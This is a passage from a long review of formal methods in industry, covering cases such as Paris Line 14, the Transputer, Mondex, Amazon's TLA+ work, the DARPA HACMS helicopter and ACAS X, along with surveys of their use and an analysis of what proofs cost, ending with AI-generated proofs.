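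The developers used B only for the safety-critical third of each system. They replaced unit tests with tests of the whole system, all of which passed. Woodcock and colleagues report that dropping the unit tests cut costs significantly, and Amey makes the same case for dropping them. Tests of the whole system can still reveal a requirement missing from the specification.

Later orders suggest that operators were satisfied. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, lists the systems on Line 1 in Paris and the Canarsie line in New York among the descendants of Line 14's system. Engineers also used B to analyse Alstom's U400 train-control system as a whole, and about 100 metro lines now use it. Repeat orders are weaker evidence than a count of faults in service, though, and neither survey gives such a count for these lines.

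More recent railway work has used formal models to examine a new design before anyone builds it. One team modelled Hybrid ERTMS Level 3, a European signalling concept, in B and found more than 30 issues. They then ran the model itself, instead of ordinary software, in a real-life demonstration. This avoids the risk that a programmer will misread the specification, but the model still needs correct information about where the trains are.

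### A chip and a payment card

No second team built Line 14 in the usual way, so nobody can say how much time B saved or added. The chip company Inmos did have something like a second team for its T800 Transputer, a microprocessor with a built-in unit for floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Development began in 1986, and when it became clear that conventional development would require months of testing, a formal project started alongside the conventional one.

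The formal team first translated the official standard for floating-point arithmetic from English into Z, and in doing so found that one of the standard's requirements cannot always be met. If a program attempts something invalid, such as taking the square root of a negative number, the standard requires information about the error to survive through later calculations.

The team then tried to prove that an existing arithmetic program met the standard. In doing so, they found errors in rounding and in calculating remainders, which only a very small class of test inputs would have revealed. After correcting the program, they used a tool to transform it into microcode, the chip's lowest-level instructions. Each transformation followed a law that preserves what the program does.

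The formal project finished at least three months before the conventional one. Geoff Barrett, who worked on it, estimated that each month of delay would have cost $1 million. Users later found two bugs in the floating-point microcode. One came from the program that translated the verified microcode into code for the chip, and the other came from optimising that code by hand. Both bugs were introduced after the last verified step, which fits the pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found in distributed systems.

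This is one of the few direct comparisons between a formal and a conventional project. But it covers only one chip, and floating-point arithmetic was unusually well suited to formal methods because a detailed standard for it already existed.

The American avionics company Rockwell Collins tried to specify a small operating system in a language called RAISE, but the project failed. Engineers found the language too complex, and its tools could not help with proofs. The company later had more success using a theorem prover on the microcode of its AAMP5 processor. As a test, it planted two very subtle errors in the microcode before giving it to the verification team at SRI International, a research institute. The team found both. Two errors are a small sample, but planting them let Rockwell Collins check whether the team had missed either one.

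In the early 1990s, National Westminster Bank and the software house Platform Seven developed the Mondex card, a form of electronic cash. One card could pay another directly, without a bank approving each payment, so anyone who broke the system could create money. The developers sought the highest British and European security rating of the time, which required a formal proof.

The abstract level of the specification defined security, including the properties "no value is created" and "all value is accounted for", and the concrete level described the messages that the cards exchange. The proof had to show that the concrete level satisfies the abstract one no matter when someone pulls a card out of its reader.

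Suppose the power fails after £5 has left the payer's card but before it reaches the other card. No money has been created, so the first property still holds. To satisfy the second, the system must keep track of the missing £5.

The 200-page proof, written by hand, uncovered a flaw in one of the minor protocols. The verifiers presented the flaw to Platform Seven as a story in which an attacker compromises the system, and the company changed the design. Another small change would have made the proof much easier, but the company considered it too expensive because programmers were already well into building the card. This supports Luckcuck's advice to plan for verification from the start.

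Mondex received its certificate in 1999, the first product to reach that level. The evaluators also tested it rigorously and found no errors in the parts the formal work had covered. In 2006 eight research groups returned to Mondex to see whether tools could now do the checking. Mechanising the original proofs cost about 10% as much as the original development.

### Cloud protocols at Amazon

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, began using formal methods in 2011, mostly on designs. As with Mondex, messages can go missing and machines can stop halfway through a task, but on a much larger scale. Its storage service S3 handles more than 10 million requests a second, so an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request would happen about every 100 seconds.

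DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in 2012, shows what model checking added. It keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Newcombe and colleagues report that one of them, Tim Rath, tested the system for long periods and simulated a network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also wrote informal proofs, which caught several early mistakes. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks.

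The model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries, 35 steps long in its shortest version, that could destroy data. Even if only two things could happen at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length, so it's not surprising that reviews and tests had missed this one.

Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, tried TLA+ on an algorithm with a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. Munteanu spent two weeks learning the language and writing the specification, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but the model checker showed that the problem could still occur with it, so the team had to design a stronger one.

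This second result is probably more important than the first. The team already knew about the bug before they used TLA+, but without the model checker they would have shipped a fix that didn't work.

The checks found problems only in the properties that engineers chose to check. One team used TLA+ on a system for managing locks, which stop two programs from changing the same data at once. TLA+ increased the team's confidence but missed a liveness bug because nobody had checked liveness.

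Many engineers struggled with TLA+, so Amazon has been developing P, a more familiar language, since 2019. One of its main uses was a change to S3. For years, a customer who replaced a file and immediately read it back might briefly receive the old version. In late 2020 Amazon began to guarantee the latest version. This required difficult changes to the index S3 uses to find files, and Brooker and Desai report that modelling the new design in P eliminated several bugs early on. Ter Beek and colleagues credit a different tool, Dafny, with verifying S3's consistency. Both accounts have an Amazon employee among their authors, so teams may have used the two tools for different parts of the work.

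Amazon has also used formal methods to make systems faster. Aurora, another of its databases, spreads data over several machines, which must exchange messages before they can save a transaction. Engineers modelled this protocol in P and TLA+ and found a way to reduce the exchange from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening any safety property. In another project, engineers increased the speed of a common encryption method by up to 94% on one of Amazon's processors and used a theorem prover to show that the faster code was correct.

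Until recently, most of this work covered only the design. When engineers asked how they could know that the program matched the verified design, Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know". Since 2023 Amazon has narrowed this gap with PObserve, its tool for comparing logs with a P specification.

Amazon engineers implemented the company's permissions language, Cedar, in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for verification. They proved that this implementation has a variety of security properties. Customers use a separate version written in Rust, a faster language. Amazon gives both versions the same inputs and looks for differences, so the evidence for the Rust version combines the proof about the Dafny version with a large number of tests.

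A company can also avoid having two versions by generating the program from the model. ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto microchips, does this for some of its control software. Its engineers describe a component as a state machine, sometimes one with billions of states. A model checker then checks for problems such as deadlock, in which two components wait for each other forever, and a tool generates the code.

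ASML's machines move physical parts with great precision, so they resemble robots more than databases do. But the company says it can't yet verify every property it cares about because its systems are too large and complex. It uses runtime verification during testing to cover some of the rest. Its account doesn't include bug figures from before and after it adopted formal methods.

### Attackers aboard a helicopter

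*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project in which DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested formal methods as a way to protect vehicles from hackers. The project began with a small open-source quadcopter and later included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry up to two pilots.

DARPA hired a red team of professional attackers and gave them six weeks with the original vehicles and all their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator, crashing the operator's computer and then flying it themselves.

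Researchers then rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines that they described as high-assurance. They did not prove that all this code flies the aircraft correctly. They proved three narrower properties:

- The software never reads or writes outside the memory reserved for the data it is using. Attackers often exploit such errors to run their own code.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
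- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors.

The third property doesn't cover jamming, because a jammed message never arrives. The project also assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the aircraft.

The red team got another six weeks and failed to break in. This is weaker evidence for the value of proof than it appears, because the original quadcopter had almost no security. Adding credentials would have stopped the earlier attack even without any proofs. The researchers had also changed the processor and the operating system, so the comparison mixes the effects of several improvements.

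In a second test, researchers added a camera program running on Linux, which they had not verified, to the computer running the software that communicates with the ground. The seL4 kernel kept the two apart. The researchers then gave the red team full control of the Linux side, as if the attackers had already broken in.

The attackers could do whatever they liked to the camera program. During one quadcopter flight they destroyed the program, but the aircraft kept flying normally. In six weeks they never got out of their part of the computer on either the quadcopter or the helicopter. Boeing's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new software.

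Here the proof ruled out whole classes of attack from inside the computer, which a login check could not do. The attackers' six weeks of failed attempts are consistent with the proof and give some reason to think its assumptions hold, though they can't show that no attack exists.

In the last phase, the helicopter received a verified geofence, which overrides other commands if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. In a demonstration, malicious software could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a disloyal mechanic installed it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

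Fisher and colleagues also describe studies of how to apply the tools to ground robots, satellites and automated military trucks. These were demonstrations and plans, so they don't show how the tools perform in operational use.

### A collision-avoidance system with billions of counterexamples

ACAS X is a family of systems designed to prevent aircraft from colliding in flight. Researchers compressed the version for unmanned aircraft into neural networks. The version for airliners gives the pilot vertical instructions, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not climb".

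These instructions come from a huge table of scores, not from hand-written rules. The designers estimated how aircraft are likely to move, and an optimisation program then scored each possible instruction in each situation, with a large penalty for near-collisions and a small one for unnecessary alerts. The table resembles a learned component in that its behaviour comes from optimisation and no person can read through it.

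Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked ACAS X without analysing the optimisation that produced its lookup table. For each instruction, they worked out where the other aircraft can be without any danger of a near-collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They proved in KeYmaera that these "safe regions" are correct, then compared them with the table.

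A simple case shows what a safe region looks like. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, and one receives the instruction to climb. Let c be the speed at which they approach each other, v the required rate of climb and a the pilot's upward acceleration. If the pilot reacts at once, the horizontal distance must be more than

500 + c × (100/v + v/(2a))

The part in brackets is the time needed to gain 100 feet. A climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. The researchers assume an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, so gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 feet per second, the instruction is safe from about 4,940 feet away. A pilot who flies level for five seconds before reacting needs another 4,000 feet.

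The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points in the table but left out one recently added instruction. With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's choice fell outside the safe region although another instruction would have been safe.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate, and 4,000 feet away horizontally. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft swap heights and pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is not to climb, so the pilot's aircraft levels off after rising another 155 feet. The other aircraft keeps descending, and the two pass only about 66 feet apart vertically.

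The instruction turned a harmless encounter into a near-collision. Investigators traced the problem mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the designers started to improve them. This is a very good result for formal methods because the analysis found a mistake that a well-funded design team had missed, early enough to change the product.

The 2.3% figure doesn't mean that one encounter in 43 is dangerous, because the grid counts rare situations as heavily as common ones. The model also didn't account for later instructions, which ACAS X would often have used to correct itself. The researchers didn't prove all of the other 97.7% safe, because that share includes situations in which no instruction could have helped.

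The analysis also didn't cover situations between grid points or the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. It assumed that both aircraft's positions were known perfectly and that neither aircraft turned. It also assumed that the other aircraft kept a constant speed and direction, although its pilot may be trying to avoid a collision too. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002 even though both had received instructions from an earlier system, TCAS.

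The later paper *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxed this last assumption by treating the encounter as a game between the two pilots. It proved conditions under which one pilot can always avoid a collision, whatever the other does within known limits. The limits are essential because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

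ACAS X has since entered service. The European Union (2025) accepts the airliner version as an alternative to TCAS, and the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that it is now replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. After the fatal collision near Washington in January 2025, American accident investigators recommended making ACAS X mandatory, according to The Air Current. The formal work improved the design, but the 2015 analysis examined a development version, and standards bodies did not finalise the system until 2018. The analysis is therefore not a proof about the equipment that airliners now carry.

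### What carries over to cars and robots

Line 14 is the closest of these projects to a fully autonomous vehicle, and it has carried passengers for decades. But its builders avoided the hardest problem, recognising pedestrians, by running the trains on closed track and installing platform doors to keep people off it. The software mainly needs data on where the trains are and whether the doors are closed, which equipment can report reliably.

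A driverless car, like a train, must be able to stop in time, and engineers could verify its braking rules in much the same way. They couldn't easily split its software into a critical third and a less critical rest, as on Line 14, because the critical part there consisted of explicit rules, while one of the most critical parts of a car is the learned component that detects pedestrians. The Paris approach looks promising for robots in fenced areas such as warehouses, where conditions are much closer to those of the metro.

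The separation in the helicopter transfers more directly to cars, because whether a camera program can alter the memory of the flight controls depends on the computer, not on rain or traffic. A car needs the same protection between, say, its entertainment system and its brakes.

Unlike the helicopter, which could fly without its camera program, a driverless car needs its vision software to drive. If attackers made that software report an empty road, separation would protect the planner's code. But the planner might still act on the false report, so the car would also need an independent sensor.

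Amazon's methods suit the parts of an autonomous system that exchange messages. A fleet of warehouse robots has to agree on which robot may enter an aisle, even if a message arrives late or a robot restarts. This is nearly the same problem as keeping copies of a database consistent. Engineers can list the relevant faults and have a model checker try them in every order. Amazon's engineers also write down every property of the environment that a design relies on. Robot designers could do the same, though physical conditions such as a slippery floor are harder to describe than lost messages.

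The ACAS X analysis may be the most useful model for systems that learn or optimise their behaviour. The researchers left the optimised table unchanged, proved which decisions were safe, and then searched the table for decisions outside the safe set. Engineers could check a learned driving controller against a proved stopping distance in the same way.

This kind of advance check couldn't cover a whole city street. Two aircraft in open sky can be described with a handful of numbers, yet the ACAS X table still had 649 billion points. Adding a second intruder with its own position and speed would multiply that enormously. A car would have to check each decision as it made it, as the monitor for ground robots does. Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar approach for ACAS X, using safe regions to block or replace dangerous instructions during flight.

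## How strong the industrial evidence is

The successes on trains, chips, cloud services and aircraft show that formal methods can work in industry, but not how often they do, because companies rarely publish their failures. Estimating the success rate requires a survey of many projects. Researchers would also need to compare similar projects with and without formal methods to tell whether the methods caused a good result, rather than talented engineers or a generous budget.

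### The survey of 62 projects

Woodcock and colleagues collected data between November 2007 and December 2008 on 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. People who had worked on the projects supplied the data for 56 of them, and the researchers took the other six from published accounts. The questionnaire asked how formal methods had affected time, cost and quality:

| | Improved | No effect or no data | Worsened |
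|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| Cost | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Quality | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Three times as many respondents reported saving time as losing it, and five times as many reported lower costs as higher ones. But the middle column is the largest for both time and cost, and it includes both projects that saw no change and projects where the effect was unknown. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a shorter account of the same survey by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, reports that only half the projects gave any information about costs. If all the projects that gave none had cost more than usual, 57% of the total would have lost money by using formal methods and 37% would have saved it. This is unlikely, but the survey doesn't rule it out.

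The quality figure has fewer gaps, but it rests on respondents' opinions of how their software compared with what another method would have produced. When they explained the improvement, 36% mentioned finding faults, 12% a better design and 10% greater confidence that the software was correct, which developers can have even if the software is no better. One respondent presumed that maintenance had become much cheaper, but admitted that this rested on hypothetical fault rates for conventional software.

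The choice of projects is a bigger problem. Woodcock and colleagues sent an open invitation to as many communities as they could, but they concede that the sample may favour their own contacts, and they expect it to under-represent people who saw no value in formal methods. The answers fit this bias, as 95% agreed that their project had used formal methods successfully, nobody disagreed, and nobody ruled out using similar methods again. It would be remarkable if 62 teams had tried any software technique without a single failure, so the survey probably missed the failures.

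About 85% of the responses also came from projects whose staff already had some experience with formal methods. Even if the figures are accurate, they may not apply to a robotics company whose engineers have none.

Bicarregui and colleagues stress that their study is "not a statistical survey" and gives no basis for general conclusions. It is still good evidence that formal methods had spread to many industries by 2008, with 16 of the projects in transport and 12 in finance, and that many of the people who used them wanted to continue.

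### Twelve cases from 1993

Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, studied fewer projects in more depth. Canada's nuclear regulator and two American government bodies commissioned the work. The researchers chose twelve cases from about 60, sent each organisation a questionnaire and then interviewed people who had worked on each project. They judged whether formal methods had done better or worse than the organisation's usual approach.

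Nine of the cases were commercial products or systems that needed a regulator's approval. For these, the ratings were:

| Effect on | Positive | Neutral | Negative | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of the product | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effort of development | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of the product | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Time to market | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

As in the later survey, people praised the quality and mostly couldn't give the cost. But the ratings for effort are less favorable here, since formal methods made no clear difference in four of the six rated cases. One of the four is IBM's CICS, whose developers claimed a 9% saving.

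The shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada received the neutral rating for quality. Engineers applied formal methods to the software after it was written. The regulator gained enough confidence to stop treating the software as an obstacle to a licence, but did not claim that it had improved. For a regulator, justified confidence may be worth paying for even if the product stays the same.

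Craigen and colleagues admit to "vested interests" in formal methods, and they asked a review committee to comment on their drafts. They also say they can draw only limited scientific conclusions because so many things affect a project's success. Their sample is more believable because it includes a failure, an attempt to introduce formal methods at Hewlett-Packard. However, the two surveys are not independent, because both include the Paris signalling system SACEM and the Transputer chip.

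### Studies that compare

Gleirscher and Marmsoler listed 36 earlier studies of how people use and adopt formal methods. Most are opinions, case studies or summaries of other work, and only one is a laboratory experiment. They name studies by Pfleeger and Hatton and by Sobel and Clarkson as examples of the rare ones that compare formal methods with something else.

Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton examined the fault records of an air-traffic information system in *Investigating the Influence of Formal Methods* (1997). Praxis had designed some parts formally and others informally. The finished system was very reliable, but Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling evidence that formal design by itself had produced better code. Because they compared parts of a single project, differences between companies or customers could not explain the result. But the choice of which parts to design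 formally was not random, and some parts may have been harder than others. Praxis also tested the whole system thoroughly, so the study can't separate the effect of formal specification from the effect of testing.

Sobel and Clarkson (2002) compared teams of students who wrote a program to control lifts. All the teams trained in formal methods passed the researchers' tests, but fewer than half of the other teams did. Daniel Berry and Walter Tichy criticised the design of the experiment. The students had not been assigned at random, and those who chose the formal-methods courses had received extra teaching and may have been more motivated. These differences between the groups could account for much of the result.

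IBM's claims about CICS come from a before-and-after comparison. Craigen and colleagues report that customers found 60% fewer errors needing repair, but most customers had not yet installed the new release, so fewer people were using it and could report errors. IBM had also added a design stage to its development process, which could have reduced errors without any formal notation.

In a more recent project, engineers in Japan used the formal specification language VDM++ to develop software for a chip that lets mobile phones serve as electronic purses and travel tickets. Woodcock and colleagues report that the engineers found 440 defects in the requirements and specifications, 278 of them directly through VDM++. Reviewers found 162 of these by reading the formal specification, and the engineers found the other 116 by running tests on it. These counts don't show how many of the 278 defects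 an equally careful review of an ordinary specification would have caught.

The parallel teams on the Transputer and at British Aerospace allowed a better comparison, but only one team used each method, so a difference in results could have come from the teams' skill rather than the methods.

Writers who favour formal methods sometimes overstate the evidence. In *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) write that "studies have shown" that formal methods reduce development costs. For this claim they cite one article, by Bowen and Hinchey, which Gleirscher and Marmsoler classify as expert opinion.

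### If they work, why do so few engineers use them?

Companies want software with fewer faults at low cost. Critics argue that if formal methods provided this, most companies would have adopted them by now. The strength of this argument depends on why companies haven't.

Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, put the question to 170 experts, of whom 130 replied. They could choose several reasons:

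| Reason for limited use in industry | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods don't fit well into industrial development | 66.9% |
| They have a steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
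| They cost too much and add no visible value at once | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |
| They focus on the wrong problems | 7.7% |

Most of these experts have built careers on formal methods, so it isn't surprising that they rarely blamed the methods. Their less favourable answers are more informative. About 38% thought that people could definitely or probably design trustworthy systems without formal methods, and several cited aircraft as an example. About 35% doubted that formal methods make software development cheaper.

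### Reasons that count against the methods

In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, where handling large systems came out as the toughest obstacle, people with more than three years' experience were significantly more likely to call it tough than people with less. If the problem were mainly a lack of training, we would expect the opposite. The experienced respondents may have attempted larger systems, but that would also suggest that the difficulty is real. (The sample is a weak one. By the researchers' own estimate, only 1 to 2% of the people they reached replied.)

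For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who prove that programs meet their specifications, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most of the 30 worked in universities or the public sector, and 17 had helped develop tools they used. These people have reason to speak well of proof, so their complaints deserve attention. Ten brought up costs and benefits as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twelve raised the difficulty of keeping proofs up to date when the program changes. Eight complained that proofs can break after a small, apparently harmless edit.

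Eleven said that verification works only when the requirements are clear. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to introduce formal tools to engineers working on electronic-warfare software at the defence company BAE Systems. The engineers had documented what the whole system should do but not what each function should do, so the team had nothing to translate into formal conditions. The team also did not have models of all the system's components, which ruled out most model checking.

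Hewlett-Packard's failure shows a different limit. A group there used a formal language to specify a database for monitoring patients. Formal methods offered the company little that it needed, because it could already achieve high quality in other ways and mainly wanted to get the product to market quickly.

### Training, tools and incentives

Lack of training is a barrier, but companies can overcome it. None of the 50 to 60 people on the Japanese chip project knew VDM++ when it began. They received training, had an outside consultant throughout, and released software that went into millions of chips. But proof is harder to learn than specification, and 19 of the 29 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed said that verification requires a lot of expertise.

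The engineers at BAE Systems were unwilling to learn a new annotation language. To verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9, Li and colleagues had to write seven lines of annotation. Some of these only helped the tool prove that the loop ends, which is obvious to a beginner. Training would help an engineer write the seven lines faster, but all seven would still be needed. A better tool could require fewer, as another tool that Li and colleagues tried did.

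The automatic tools that Li and colleagues ran on the code needed no annotations, but together they produced more than 160,000 reports of possible faults. About 40,000 of these concerned library code that the engineers had not written. At one minute per report, one person would need about a year to read the remaining 120,000.

The tools also gave different results when Li and colleagues tried several on a short program with known bugs. Infer, a formal tool, found nothing, and neither did the ordinary checker they used as a baseline. IKOS, another formal tool, gave 17 warnings but missed a memory leak that a third one found. Li and colleagues worked with a single team and ran no formal user study, so other companies might have an easier time, but these results would still give an engineer good reason to hesitate.

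Complaints about tools go back more than thirty years. Craigen and colleagues wrote in 1993 that industry needed robust tools instead of research prototypes. About a quarter of the projects in the 2009 survey reported the same problem, as did two-thirds of the experts in 2020, and 13 of the 29 interviewees in 2025 described the tools as immature. Advocates can no longer attribute this problem to the field being young.

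Formal methods may lack good tools because the tools are unusually hard to build, or because nobody has much reason to build them. Many of the experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues said that universities reward new results and give researchers little credit or money for maintaining software. The experts were almost evenly divided over whether universities or companies should develop professional tools. Both explanations are probably partly right, since academic incentives can't explain why a proof breaks after a small edit.

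Incentives also affect the companies that might use the tools. One expert complained that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development". A company that can sell faulty software and repair it later at little cost has no financial reason to pay for proof, even if proof would benefit its customers. If this explanation is right, formal methods should be most common where faults cost the maker the most. The experts' accounts fit this. Several said there is virtually no gap between research and practice at hardware companies, which cannot easily repair a chip after selling it. Of the 29 people interviewed in 2025, 22 named the criticality of the software as a key factor in deciding whether to verify it.

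The critics have a good argument against using formal methods on most software. It applies much less to a robot's braking logic, where a fault can kill someone and the manufacturer may have to recall every vehicle. Evidence that companies making safety-critical systems had tried formal methods and given them up would strengthen the argument, but none of these surveys was designed to find such companies.

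Low use also weakens the evidence. Managers hesitate because nobody can show them reliable figures, and they are scarce partly because few companies use formal methods and fewer still measure the results. Bicarregui and colleagues noticed that published accounts hardly ever describe a company's second project, which is a serious gap because the first project includes the cost of learning. When Rockwell Collins verified the microcode of a second processor, the cost of each verified instruction fell almost tenfold.

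Some of these barriers may already be lower than the surveys suggest. Eight of the 29 interviewees looked forward to AI that would write specifications and proofs, and AI now provides much of that help with proofs. A team like the one at BAE Systems would still have to decide what each function should do.

### A study that could settle the question

In a better survey, companies would register every project that plans to use formal methods before anyone knows how it will turn out, and then report all the results, including those of abandoned projects. This would capture the missing failures, but showing whether formal methods caused the successes would still take a randomised trial.

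Suppose researchers recruited professional teams to build the same component, such as the software that decides when a warehouse robot must stop, and gave every team the same number of hours. Half the teams, chosen at random, would spend some of those hours on formal methods, including any training they needed, and the others would spend them on more testing. Independent testers who didn't know which teams had used formal methods would then run all the components through the same hidden scenarios and count the dangerous failures.

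Random assignment would answer Berry and Tichy's criticism, because the more motivated engineers would be about equally likely to join either team. Giving both teams equal hours would test the rival idea that a company gets more safety by spending the same money on testing. The researchers should also change the requirements halfway through to measure the work of updating proofs. Each team should then build a second component, to separate the effort of learning formal methods from the effort of using them.

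Such a trial would take a lot of engineering time. Suppose 50% of the testing teams and 80% of the formal-methods teams would deliver a component with no dangerous failures. The researchers would need about 39 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With three engineers per team working for three months, the trial would take more than 58 person-years. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more teams.

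A clear result from the trial would show whether an hour spent on formal methods prevents more dangerous faults than an hour of extra testing, which none of the existing surveys or comparisons can show. The result would apply mainly to components like the one in the trial, and it couldn't show that formal methods make failures as rare as one in a billion hours.

A large company could run a cheaper trial on its own products by choosing at random which new components get a formal specification, then comparing the faults that turn up over the next few years. The engineers would know which components had a specification and might test those less, so the company would also have to record testing hours.

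## The objection that proof costs too much

A company that can't wait for such a trial still has to decide whether to pay for a proof. The critics Hall answered in 1990 said formal methods raise costs. For the next 35 years they were mostly right about proof, as opposed to specification. In 2026 AI systems began to write very large proofs in weeks. Whether this answers the objection for cars and robots depends on which costs have fallen.

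### When a proof pays for itself

A proof is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent:

C < q × f × L

Here C is the cost of the proof, q is the chance that the component has a serious fault that the usual tests missed, f is the chance that the proof would expose that fault, and L is the loss if the fault reaches the public. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that most software has not met this condition, because its bugs cost less than the proofs that would have removed them.

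Suppose a company has 4,500 driverless cars, about as many as Waymo, and a braking controller half the size of seL4, the verified operating-system core. At the rate of the seL4 project, the proof would take ten person-years, or $2.5 million if a person-year costs $250,000. The remaining figures are guesses that keep the arithmetic simple. The chance of a serious missed fault is 10%, and the proof would expose 80% of such faults. A fault that got through would cost the company $15 million in repairs, lawsuits and lost business. It would also cost the people it injured $30 million for which they would not be compensated.

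The proof would save the company an expected 0.1 × 0.8 × $15 million = $1.2 million, so the company won't buy it. The expected saving for everyone affected, including the company, is $3.6 million, which makes the proof worth buying overall. Kleppmann makes the same point when he calls bugs a negative externality, a cost that falls on users instead of the developer. If a law made the company pay the full $45 million, it would buy the proof at the same price.

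Whether a proof is worth its cost also depends on fleet size, because the proof costs the same however many cars run the software, while the loss grows with the number of cars. If the loss is proportional to the number of cars, the proof is worth its cost to the company above 9,375 cars and to society above 3,125. A firm with forty warehouse robots is far below both thresholds.

So far the calculation compares proof with doing nothing, which overstates the value of proof. Suppose $500,000 of extra testing would find half of the missed faults. The company should do that first, because it would prevent much more loss per dollar. The proof could then prevent only $1.8 million of everyone's losses, which is less than it costs. The faults that survive extra testing may be the kind that proof is best at finding, such as the one that makes the rover collide when it detects an obstacle while speeding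 up. But even a proof that exposed every remaining fault would prevent only $2.25 million in losses.

At the old price, critics have a good case even against verifying some software that can kill people. But if the chance of a missed fault were 20% instead of 10%, the proof would be worth its cost to society, and developers rarely know that chance to within a factor of two.

### What seL4 cost

The ten person-years come from seL4, the best-known verified program. It controls which programs may use which memory and devices, and by 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate that it took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The proof had 200,000 lines, so each line of C required about 23 lines of proof and half a day of verification work.

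The result was unusually strong. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that under the original theorem, the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow, so it never writes past the end of a buffer or runs instructions that an attacker has injected. Later proofs extended the theorem to the compiled code and showed that one program cannot read or change another's data without permission. The hardware model leaves out caches, the start-up process and time, so an attacker might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

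Klein and colleagues estimate that verified software of this kind costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering for embedded systems, but less than full certification to a high-assurance standard. Whether proof costs too much therefore depends on what the developer would otherwise have to pay for. Five times the normal price is too much for a car's music player, but proof might be the cheaper option for a flight computer that needs high-assurance certification anyway.

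The developers also made seL4 general enough for many products, which spreads the effort of verifying it. If twenty products use it, each one's share is one person-year. The same verified kernel protected Boeing's helicopter from its hijacked camera program, and nobody had to verify it again for that purpose.

### The second chip, and the complaint about delay

Rockwell Collins put similar effort into verifying its AAMP5 processor. Verifying the microcode took more than 300 hours per instruction, so 100 instructions would have taken 30,000 hours, or roughly 18 person-years. The hours per instruction fell almost tenfold on the next chip, partly because its instructions were simpler, but presumably also because the company had learned a lot from the first project.

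Bowen and Hinchey also blamed inexperience for formal projects that finished late. They may be right, but a manager who has promised a delivery date still needs a better estimate. Klein and colleagues used the records of the seL4 project to look for a way to estimate effort, comparing the sizes of specifications, code and proofs with the effort that each took. They found enough correlation to suggest that a method of estimating is possible, though they did not yet have one.

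Formal methods don't always cause delay, as the Transputer and the survey of 62 projects showed. But many of the surveyed projects used formal methods only for specification or model checking, so their schedules are a poor guide to how long a full proof takes.

### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Language models make plausible mistakes, which are dangerous in an ordinary program because a reviewer may miss them. In a proof they do little harm, because the proof checker rejects the faulty step and the model tries again. At the time, experts still had to guide the models, but Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. He also expected AI to increase the demand for proof, because companies would have far more code than people could review and would want the AI to prove its code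 correct.

By November 2026 Keles thought it was hard to deny that AI had made formal verification mainstream, citing a surge of new companies and interest from people leading the development of AI coding tools. This shows that formal verification is now fashionable among people who build software tools, but not how many ordinary engineering teams use it. There is much better evidence that the cost of writing proofs has fallen sharply.

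### 123 libraries in a few weeks

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem produced the proofs using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any crash it.

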